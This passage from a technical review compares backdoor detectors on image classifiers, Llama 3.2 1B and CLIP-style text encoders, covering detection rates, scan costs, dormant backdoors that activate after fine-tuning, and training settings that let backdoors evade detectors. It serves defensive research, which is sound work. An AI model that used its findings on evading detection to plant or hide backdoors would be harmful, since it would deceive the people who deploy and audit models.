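| Meta Classifier | Hate speech | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Meta Classifier | Film reviews | 73% | 50% | 33% |

The learned detector's fall from 100% to 0% is the most striking result. Conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 comparisons behind the averages, and aggressive training also did so in 12. In the others, detection stayed the same or improved, sometimes by a lot. For example, PICCOLO caught 5% of the moderately trained film-review models with a rare-word trigger and 93% of the aggressively trained ones. An attacker therefore can't rely on an extreme setting to evade every detector.

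These detectors had performed much better on TrojAI, a standard benchmark. Across 140 of its models, they caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of the clean ones.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to how the models respond at and near the true trigger. In one conservative model, the loss that trigger reconstruction tries to reduce was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 in the moderate one. Even if the search found that trigger, its loss would be too high to look suspicious. With aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar ones, so nothing guided the search toward it.

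The learned detector failed because aggressive training moved the weights far from those of the example models it learned from. Yan and colleagues suggest fixing this by adding aggressively trained models to the examples, but they don't test it.

The problem persisted in a larger model. Llama 3.2 1B is a language model with about a billion parameters, more than ten times as many as ViT-B/16. On it, Meta Classifier caught 77% of the moderate models, 17% of the conservative ones and 7% of the aggressive ones, though the task still had only two classes.

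### How far this carries over to images

The experiments with text don't directly test the attack on image classifiers, because Yan and colleagues poisoned real data from the task, and a search over words differs from a search over pixels. But they started from pretrained models and trained them further, as an attacker with a downloaded image classifier would.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for images. They poisoned different shares of the CIFAR-10 training images and, for each share, trained 48 backdoored models using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

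| Share of pictures with the trigger | DQ | MM-BD | BARBIE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 29 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| 5% | 40 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| 10% | 43 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

DQ and HTell caught fewer backdoors when fewer pictures carried the trigger, which fits the results for conservative training. BARBIE caught slightly more. These effects are much smaller than the largest ones for text, but Yu and colleagues varied only the share of poisoned pictures and tested no share below 1%.

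Lv and colleagues' attack on the ImageNet ViT resembles conservative training because it puts the trigger on only 0.2% of the substitute pictures and stops training as soon as the backdoor works well enough and the model's logits are close enough to the original's. Their loss also keeps the logits close to the original's throughout training, which Yan and colleagues' conservative setting doesn't do. I therefore expect this backdoor to be harder to detect than one from ordinary poisoning at 10%, but I am inferring this from other models.

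The results for aggressive training are harder to apply to images. Wang and colleagues' overfitting argument implies that more training on the trigger should make the backdoor easier to find. But Yan and colleagues found that long training can also leave a search with no signal to guide it, and MM-BD relies on a search of that general kind. It is not known which effect is stronger in a large image classifier.

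### Checking again after fine-tuning

The backdoors discussed so far are already active in the file the user downloads. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive until the user *fine-tunes* the model (trains it further on their own data).

A check before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model is clean afterwards. Users have to test the version they intend to deploy, even if the model-sharing site they got the original from scans every upload.

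The second check may be easier in some ways. The user now has clean pictures from the task, so they can use methods like Neural Cleanse, and the new task often has far fewer than 1,000 classes. Yu and colleagues' tests on backdoored *encoders*, which are backbones released without a head, suggest that such a check can work. They trained new heads on ResNet-18 encoders for two tasks, recognizing house numbers and German traffic signs. HTell detected 119 of the 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. BARBIE detected 108 but wrongly flagged six clean ones, while MM-BD detected seven and DQ three. However, these backdoors were not dormant, and the encoders stayed the same while the heads were trained.

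Yu and colleagues also set HTell's threshold separately for each task, using other clean and backdoored classifiers. A user doing the same can't make the clean classifiers by fine-tuning the suspect download, because every copy could inherit the same backdoor. The user has to start from a model they already trust.

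## How the detectors compare on the same large models

Hussein and colleagues ran the best head-to-head test on 1,000-class models. They tested the detectors on 1,200 vision transformers, which they had made by training a public ViT-B/16 further on ImageNet pictures. For each of the 600 backdoored models, they chose a random target class and made a new trigger by filling a 5 × 5 grid with random colours and enlarging it smoothly to 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. The backdoors reduced accuracy on pictures carrying the trigger to almost zero.

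TRIGS was trained on 1,000 of these models, half of them backdoored, and the other 200 were the test set. The table gives the AUCs on this test set and on the public CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet models that Kolouri and colleagues released.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes, VGG) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, ResNet10) | ImageNet (1,000 classes, ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
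| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| TRIGS, maximising images only | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| TRIGS, minimising images only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| TRIGS, all images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, 33-channel summary | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, K-Arm was no better than guessing and MM-BD was barely better. MM-BD's AUC was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.67 given 100 models of each kind. It classified only 51% of the models correctly as backdoored or clean. Hussein and colleagues also tried Kolouri and colleagues' learned patterns on ImageNet, but the training took too much computation and did not converge.

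K-Arm was already weak on the smaller models, so its ImageNet score is not very surprising. It scores a model by the size of the smallest patch it finds. The planted triggers here cover 1,024 pixels, more than twice the area of the natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found in a clean ImageNet VGG16. If these transformers have natural triggers of a similar size, patch size would be a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor.

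MM-BD's result on these models is harder to explain because it separated the Tiny ImageNet models perfectly. Hussein and colleagues suspect the architecture is the cause, because a backdoor in a vision transformer may not give the target class an unusually large lead over the others. The increase from 200 to 1,000 classes may also matter, and so may the way they planted the backdoors. They added each trigger to a finished classifier in one pass, with a learning rate of only 0.00001. MM-BD looks for overfitting to the trigger, and such brief training at such a low rate may cause little of it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

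TRIGS had a large advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 1,000 models made by the same people as the test models, from the same checkpoint and with triggers from the same random generator. K-Arm and MM-BD used no example models. The result is good evidence that a backdoor leaves a learnable trace in a 1,000-class transformer, but much weaker evidence that TRIGS would beat the other two on a model that somebody else had altered in some other way.

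The best version of TRIGS also changes from one dataset to the next. The 33-channel summary was the best on both small tasks, so a defender might have chosen it for ImageNet, where its AUC was 0.84 and 76% of its decisions were right. Using all 2,000 images raised these figures to 0.94 and 87%. That version has to process about 300 million numbers per model, compared with 1.7 million for the summary, and the researchers had the resources to train it only three times instead of ten. If its error rate were the same on clean and backdoored models, it would wrongly flag about 13% of clean models.

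### Eight detectors on up to 200 classes

Yu and colleagues compared HTell with seven other detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, with 10 to 200 classes. Two of the seven do not appear earlier in this report. FeatureRE reconstructs a trigger from its effect on the model's internal features, and DF-TND measures how easily small disturbances push inputs into each class. In the table, "caught" is the true positive rate and "false alarms" is the false positive rate.

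| Detector | All models: caught | All models: false alarms | Average time per model | Tiny ImageNet: caught | Tiny ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47% | 15% | not given | 61% | 16% |
| FeatureRE | 44% | 12% | 3.3 hours | 69% | 16% |
| DF-TND | 7% | 9% | 2.5 hours | 1% | 2% |
| DQ | 58% | 16% | 0.2 ms | 43% | 5% |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% | 9 minutes | 16% | 7% |
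| MM-BD | 35% | 19% | 7 minutes | 20% | 16% |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours | 92% | 68% |
| HTell | 99% | 2% | 12 ms | 99% | 0% |

(Neural Cleanse's overall figure may be a mistake, because its results on the separate datasets work out at 56%.)

The Tiny ImageNet columns cover 280 backdoored and 44 clean models, divided equally among four architectures, one of which is ViT-B/16. HTell missed two of the 280 backdoored models, so it caught at least 68 of the 70 backdoored ViT-B/16 models. It flagged none of the 44 clean models, but with so few, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. In a larger test, HTell wrongly flagged 2 of 84 clean Tiny ImageNet models.

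BARBIE caught nearly as many backdoors, but it also flagged 30 of the 44 clean models, so its alarms are very weak evidence of a backdoor. Yu and colleagues think it raised so many false alarms because they trained their clean models from scratch with different random starting points, which made the models vary more than BARBIE's ranges allow.

This comparison gave the older detectors a fairer chance than the ImageNet one did. Yu and colleagues reset every detector's threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture, using more example models for the older detectors than for HTell. To save time on the larger tasks, they ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND on only the presumed target class, which also helped those detectors. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE both did better with 200 classes than with 10, but because the search was limited to one class, we can't conclude that either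 would have picked out the right class from 200.

### Larger networks with the same ten classes

The CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues poisoned at different rates also show the effect of network size when the number of classes stays the same. Each size had 48 backdoored and 20 clean models. Each cell gives the number of backdoored models caught, then the number of clean models wrongly flagged.

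| Detector | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 37, 2 | 42, 4 | 36, 3 |
| MM-BD | 10, 3 | 10, 3 | 23, 19 |
| BARBIE | 44, 6 | 22, 5 | 13, 7 |
| HTell | 45, 0 | 48, 1 | 44, 0 |

BARBIE got steadily worse as the networks grew. Yu and colleagues gave its optimisation the same number of steps each time and suggest that larger networks may need more, so a longer search might fix some of the decline. MM-BD flagged 19 of the 20 clean ResNet-50 models, so its apparent improvement on that network probably came from flagging nearly everything.

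HTell and DQ still performed well, perhaps because both examine just the end of the network, which has only ten classes to distinguish. ResNet-50 is also less than a third of the size of ViT-B/16. None of the comparisons here includes a small network with 1,000 classes, a test that would help explain MM-BD's failure on ImageNet.

### Why the results for MM-BD disagree

On Tiny ImageNet models, MM-BD had an AUC of 1.00 in Hussein and colleagues' tests but detected 20% of backdoors in Yu and colleagues'. The results still conflict when both are expressed as accuracy. MM-BD was 97% accurate in Hussein and colleagues' tests, while its true positive rate of 20% and false positive rate of 16% in Yu and colleagues' tests would make it 52% accurate if half of the models were clean.

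A third result falls between the other two. *DISTIL* reports that MM-BD's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet models averages 75% across eleven attacks, ranging from 64.9% to 80.5%.

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies counted detections. Yu and colleagues counted a detection only if the detector also named the right target class (except for BARBIE, which can't name one). Hussein and colleagues asked only whether the model had a backdoor. MM-BD might therefore have flagged more of Yu and colleagues' backdoored models than the 20% they reported.

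The attacks differed too. The models Hussein and colleagues used all had small patches as triggers, whereas Yu and colleagues' benchmark also has triggers that are blended into the whole picture or that change between pictures. But this can't be the full explanation, because MM-BD's accuracy in *DISTIL* was only 78.6% for ordinary patches.

Architecture seems to affect detection a great deal, even when every trigger is a patch. In a test by Yu and colleagues with eight patches, MM-BD detected 2 of 32 backdoored GoogLeNets trained on CIFAR-10 and 38 of 40 PreActResNet-18s trained on traffic signs. Hussein and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet models were all ResNet10s, an architecture that may suit MM-BD.

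The stopping rule could be just as important. MM-BD runs 300 optimisation steps by default. Hussein and colleagues found that this was too few for the search to converge, so they let it run until it did. Yu and colleagues used the official code, and if they kept the default, many of their searches may have stopped before reaching the maximum margins that MM-BD compares.

Teams with some of the same members have also published different scores for the same detector on what look like the same models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, by Yu and colleagues, also tests MM-BD on 280 backdoored and 44 clean Tiny ImageNet models. It reports the same false positive rate as the HTell paper and the same running time to a tenth of a second, but it has MM-BD catching 34% of the backdoors, compared with 20% in the HTell paper. For DF-TND, it reports 27%, compared with 1%. The matching times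 suggest that both papers used the same runs and scored them differently, though neither explains how.

Similarly, Mirzaei and colleagues report 68.8% accuracy for MM-BD on the first set of TrojAI models, while *DISTIL*, which has the same first author, reports 80.5%. When results for the same detector differ this much, a lead of ten or fifteen points over an older detector is weak evidence that the new one is better. HTell's lead on Tiny ImageNet is much larger.

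### TRODO and DISTIL on their larger tasks

Mirzaei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 are a useful check on MM-BD because they again use a ResNet, ResNet-18, and have 100 classes. MM-BD was right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than TRODO (86.7%), even though TRODO had some clean pictures from the task. TRODO-Zero, which had none, was right 75.5% of the time.

On ordinary models, TRODO-Zero and MM-BD performed almost equally, averaging 79.4% and 79.3% across all five datasets. TRODO-Zero did better on models that the researchers had trained to resist small changes to their input, averaging 77.0% compared with 62.1% for MM-BD.

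TRODO and DISTIL were also tested on round 11 of TrojAI, whose models have up to 130 classes. About half of the models are backdoored, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy on round 4 | Accuracy on round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| K-Arm | 79.3% | 61.7% |
| TRODO | 82.8% | 61.3% |
| DISTIL | 84.6% | 80.4% |

These figures come from *DISTIL*. K-Arm and TRODO lost about 20 points between the two rounds, while DISTIL lost only 4. The larger number of classes in round 11 may not be the only cause, because that round also has backdoors that work only when the trigger has a particular position, colour or texture, and more decoy patterns that look like triggers but do nothing.

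On Tiny ImageNet, DISTIL's accuracy averages 86% over the eleven attacks, compared with 90% on CIFAR-10. The next best method, BTI-DBF, which is designed to separate a model's ordinary features from its backdoor features, averages 79%. TRODO averages 76%, K-Arm 59% and Neural Cleanse 55%. BTI-DBF did better than DISTIL against an attack that leaves the poisoned pictures' labels correct, and TRODO did better than DISTIL against one that computes its trigger to activate chosen neurons. MM-BD's average is nearly the same on both datasets, at 76% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 75% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

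The supplement to *DISTIL* reports that the detector's accuracy was 92.8% on ViT-B/16 and between 87.6% and 89.3% on three convolutional networks. Together with HTell's results, this makes it unlikely that every kind of test misses backdoors in vision transformers. Hussein and colleagues' explanation could still be right for MM-BD, which measures something different. The breakdown by architecture covers only DISTIL, so it doesn't show how the other detectors would have done on the same transformers.

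### What a scan costs

Most of these detectors run a separate search for each class, and some run one for each ordered pair of classes. The number of pairs rises from 90 with ten classes to 39,800 with 200 classes and 999,000 with 1,000. The table gives the average time per model in Yu and colleagues' tests on an RTX 3090 graphics card. For the first three detectors, the times on the two larger tasks are for a full search of every class.

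| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 minutes | 70 minutes | over 24 hours |
| FeatureRE | 6 minutes | 45 minutes | 14 hours |
| DF-TND | 1.5 minutes | 17 minutes | 11 hours |
| BARBIE | 3 minutes | 60 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| MM-BD | 16 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 66 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 30 minutes |
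| HTell | 8 ms | 13 ms | 15 ms |
| DQ | 0.2 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms |

The number of classes only partly explains the increase. MM-BD took about 1.6 seconds per class with 10 classes and 1.5 with 43, so its total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of classes over that range. On Tiny ImageNet it took 9 seconds per class, because the networks and images were also larger.

Detection was slower still on the vision transformer. MM-BD needed at least an hour and a half for a ViT-B/16 with 200 classes, or 27 seconds per class. At that rate, a 1,000-class ImageNet version would take 7.5 hours. Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for the 200-class transformer, which suggests more than five days for 1,000 classes. Extrapolating from its Tiny ImageNet average, BARBIE would take about 27 hours if its time grows with the number of classes, or 5.6 days if it grows with the number of pairs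 of classes.

DISTIL has the same problem with pairs. A full scan of a round 11 model took 14.4 hours on average. Even if all of those models had 130 classes, this would be 3.1 seconds per pair, and at that rate an ImageNet model would take about five weeks. *DISTIL* therefore includes a fast version that tries only one source class for each target, the one whose internal features are least similar to the target's. The reasoning is that if a pattern can turn even the most dissimilar class into the target, it must be exploiting an unusually strong shortcut.

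The fast version took 0.2 hours on round 11, so by the same calculation it would take about an hour and a half for 1,000 classes. But it tries only one source class, so it could miss a backdoor that works only on a different one.

A user checking one downloaded classifier might accept even a day of computing, since they may rely on the model for years and the attack by Lv and colleagues itself took more than an hour to plant the backdoor. Speed matters more to a model-sharing site, which has many models to scan. On one graphics card, BARBIE would take about six years to scan 10,000 models like the Tiny ImageNet ones, while HTell would take under three minutes.

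HTell is fast because it tests every class in a single pass through the head. It doesn't need a graphics card, and it averaged 83 ms per model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. These times don't include making the example models used to set the threshold. That might take most of the total time for an ImageNet architecture that nobody has calibrated the threshold for.

### Models that match pictures with text

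Many people now classify pictures with models like CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Such a model has one encoder for pictures and another for text, which place a picture and a matching description close together. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class and picks the one closest to the picture. The model has no fixed list of classes and no ordinary classification head, so a detector like HTell has nothing to probe.

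*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a detector for the text encoders of these models. The trigger here is a word or phrase that makes a backdoored encoder produce the features of whatever the attacker chose, such as "cat", regardless of the rest of the text. Inside the network, the trigger attracts most of the attention, so the features of all the words become very similar.

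AMDET searches for an artificial word with this effect. The result must also differ from both the features of the original text and the output of a trusted earlier model, such as the official CLIP.

The test covered 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models from three families (CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP). The clean models were public models trained a little further. On average, AMDET detected 89% of the backdoors, and 92% of its alarms were correct. A scan took about five and a half minutes.

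False alarms again came from natural triggers. Wang and colleagues found that even OpenAI's official CLIP has artificial words that override the rest of the text. AMDET filters these out by checking how its search loss changes around the solution, since the loss tends to be smoother and more symmetrical around a planted trigger than around a natural one. When they relaxed this check in an experiment on CLIP, AMDET caught every backdoor, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 76% to 63%. In the main tests, about 87% of the alarms on CLIP models were correct. If each test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean ones.

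This is encouraging for large pretrained models in general, but the triggers are text, so the results don't apply to image triggers such as a patch in a picture. Wang and colleagues' main results also don't include any other detector, so they don't show whether an older method would have done as well.

### The missing comparisons

None of these tests covers a backdoor planted with unrelated pictures in a 1,000-class model. The backdoors in Hussein and colleagues' 1,000-class models were planted with real ImageNet pictures. Yu and colleagues tested Lv and colleagues' attack, which uses unrelated pictures, but only on ResNet-18 models with 10 or 43 classes.

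All of these comparisons also come from researchers presenting their own detector, as does the study of more than 30,000 models. These researchers knew how to get the best results from their own method and had less reason to spend time on the others. Abad and colleagues' review proposes no new detector, but it tested only three existing ones, and none of them on ImageNet. The TrojAI competition is the closest to a large independent test, because the organisers supplied the models and other teams supplied the detectors, but its image classifiers have at most 130 classes.
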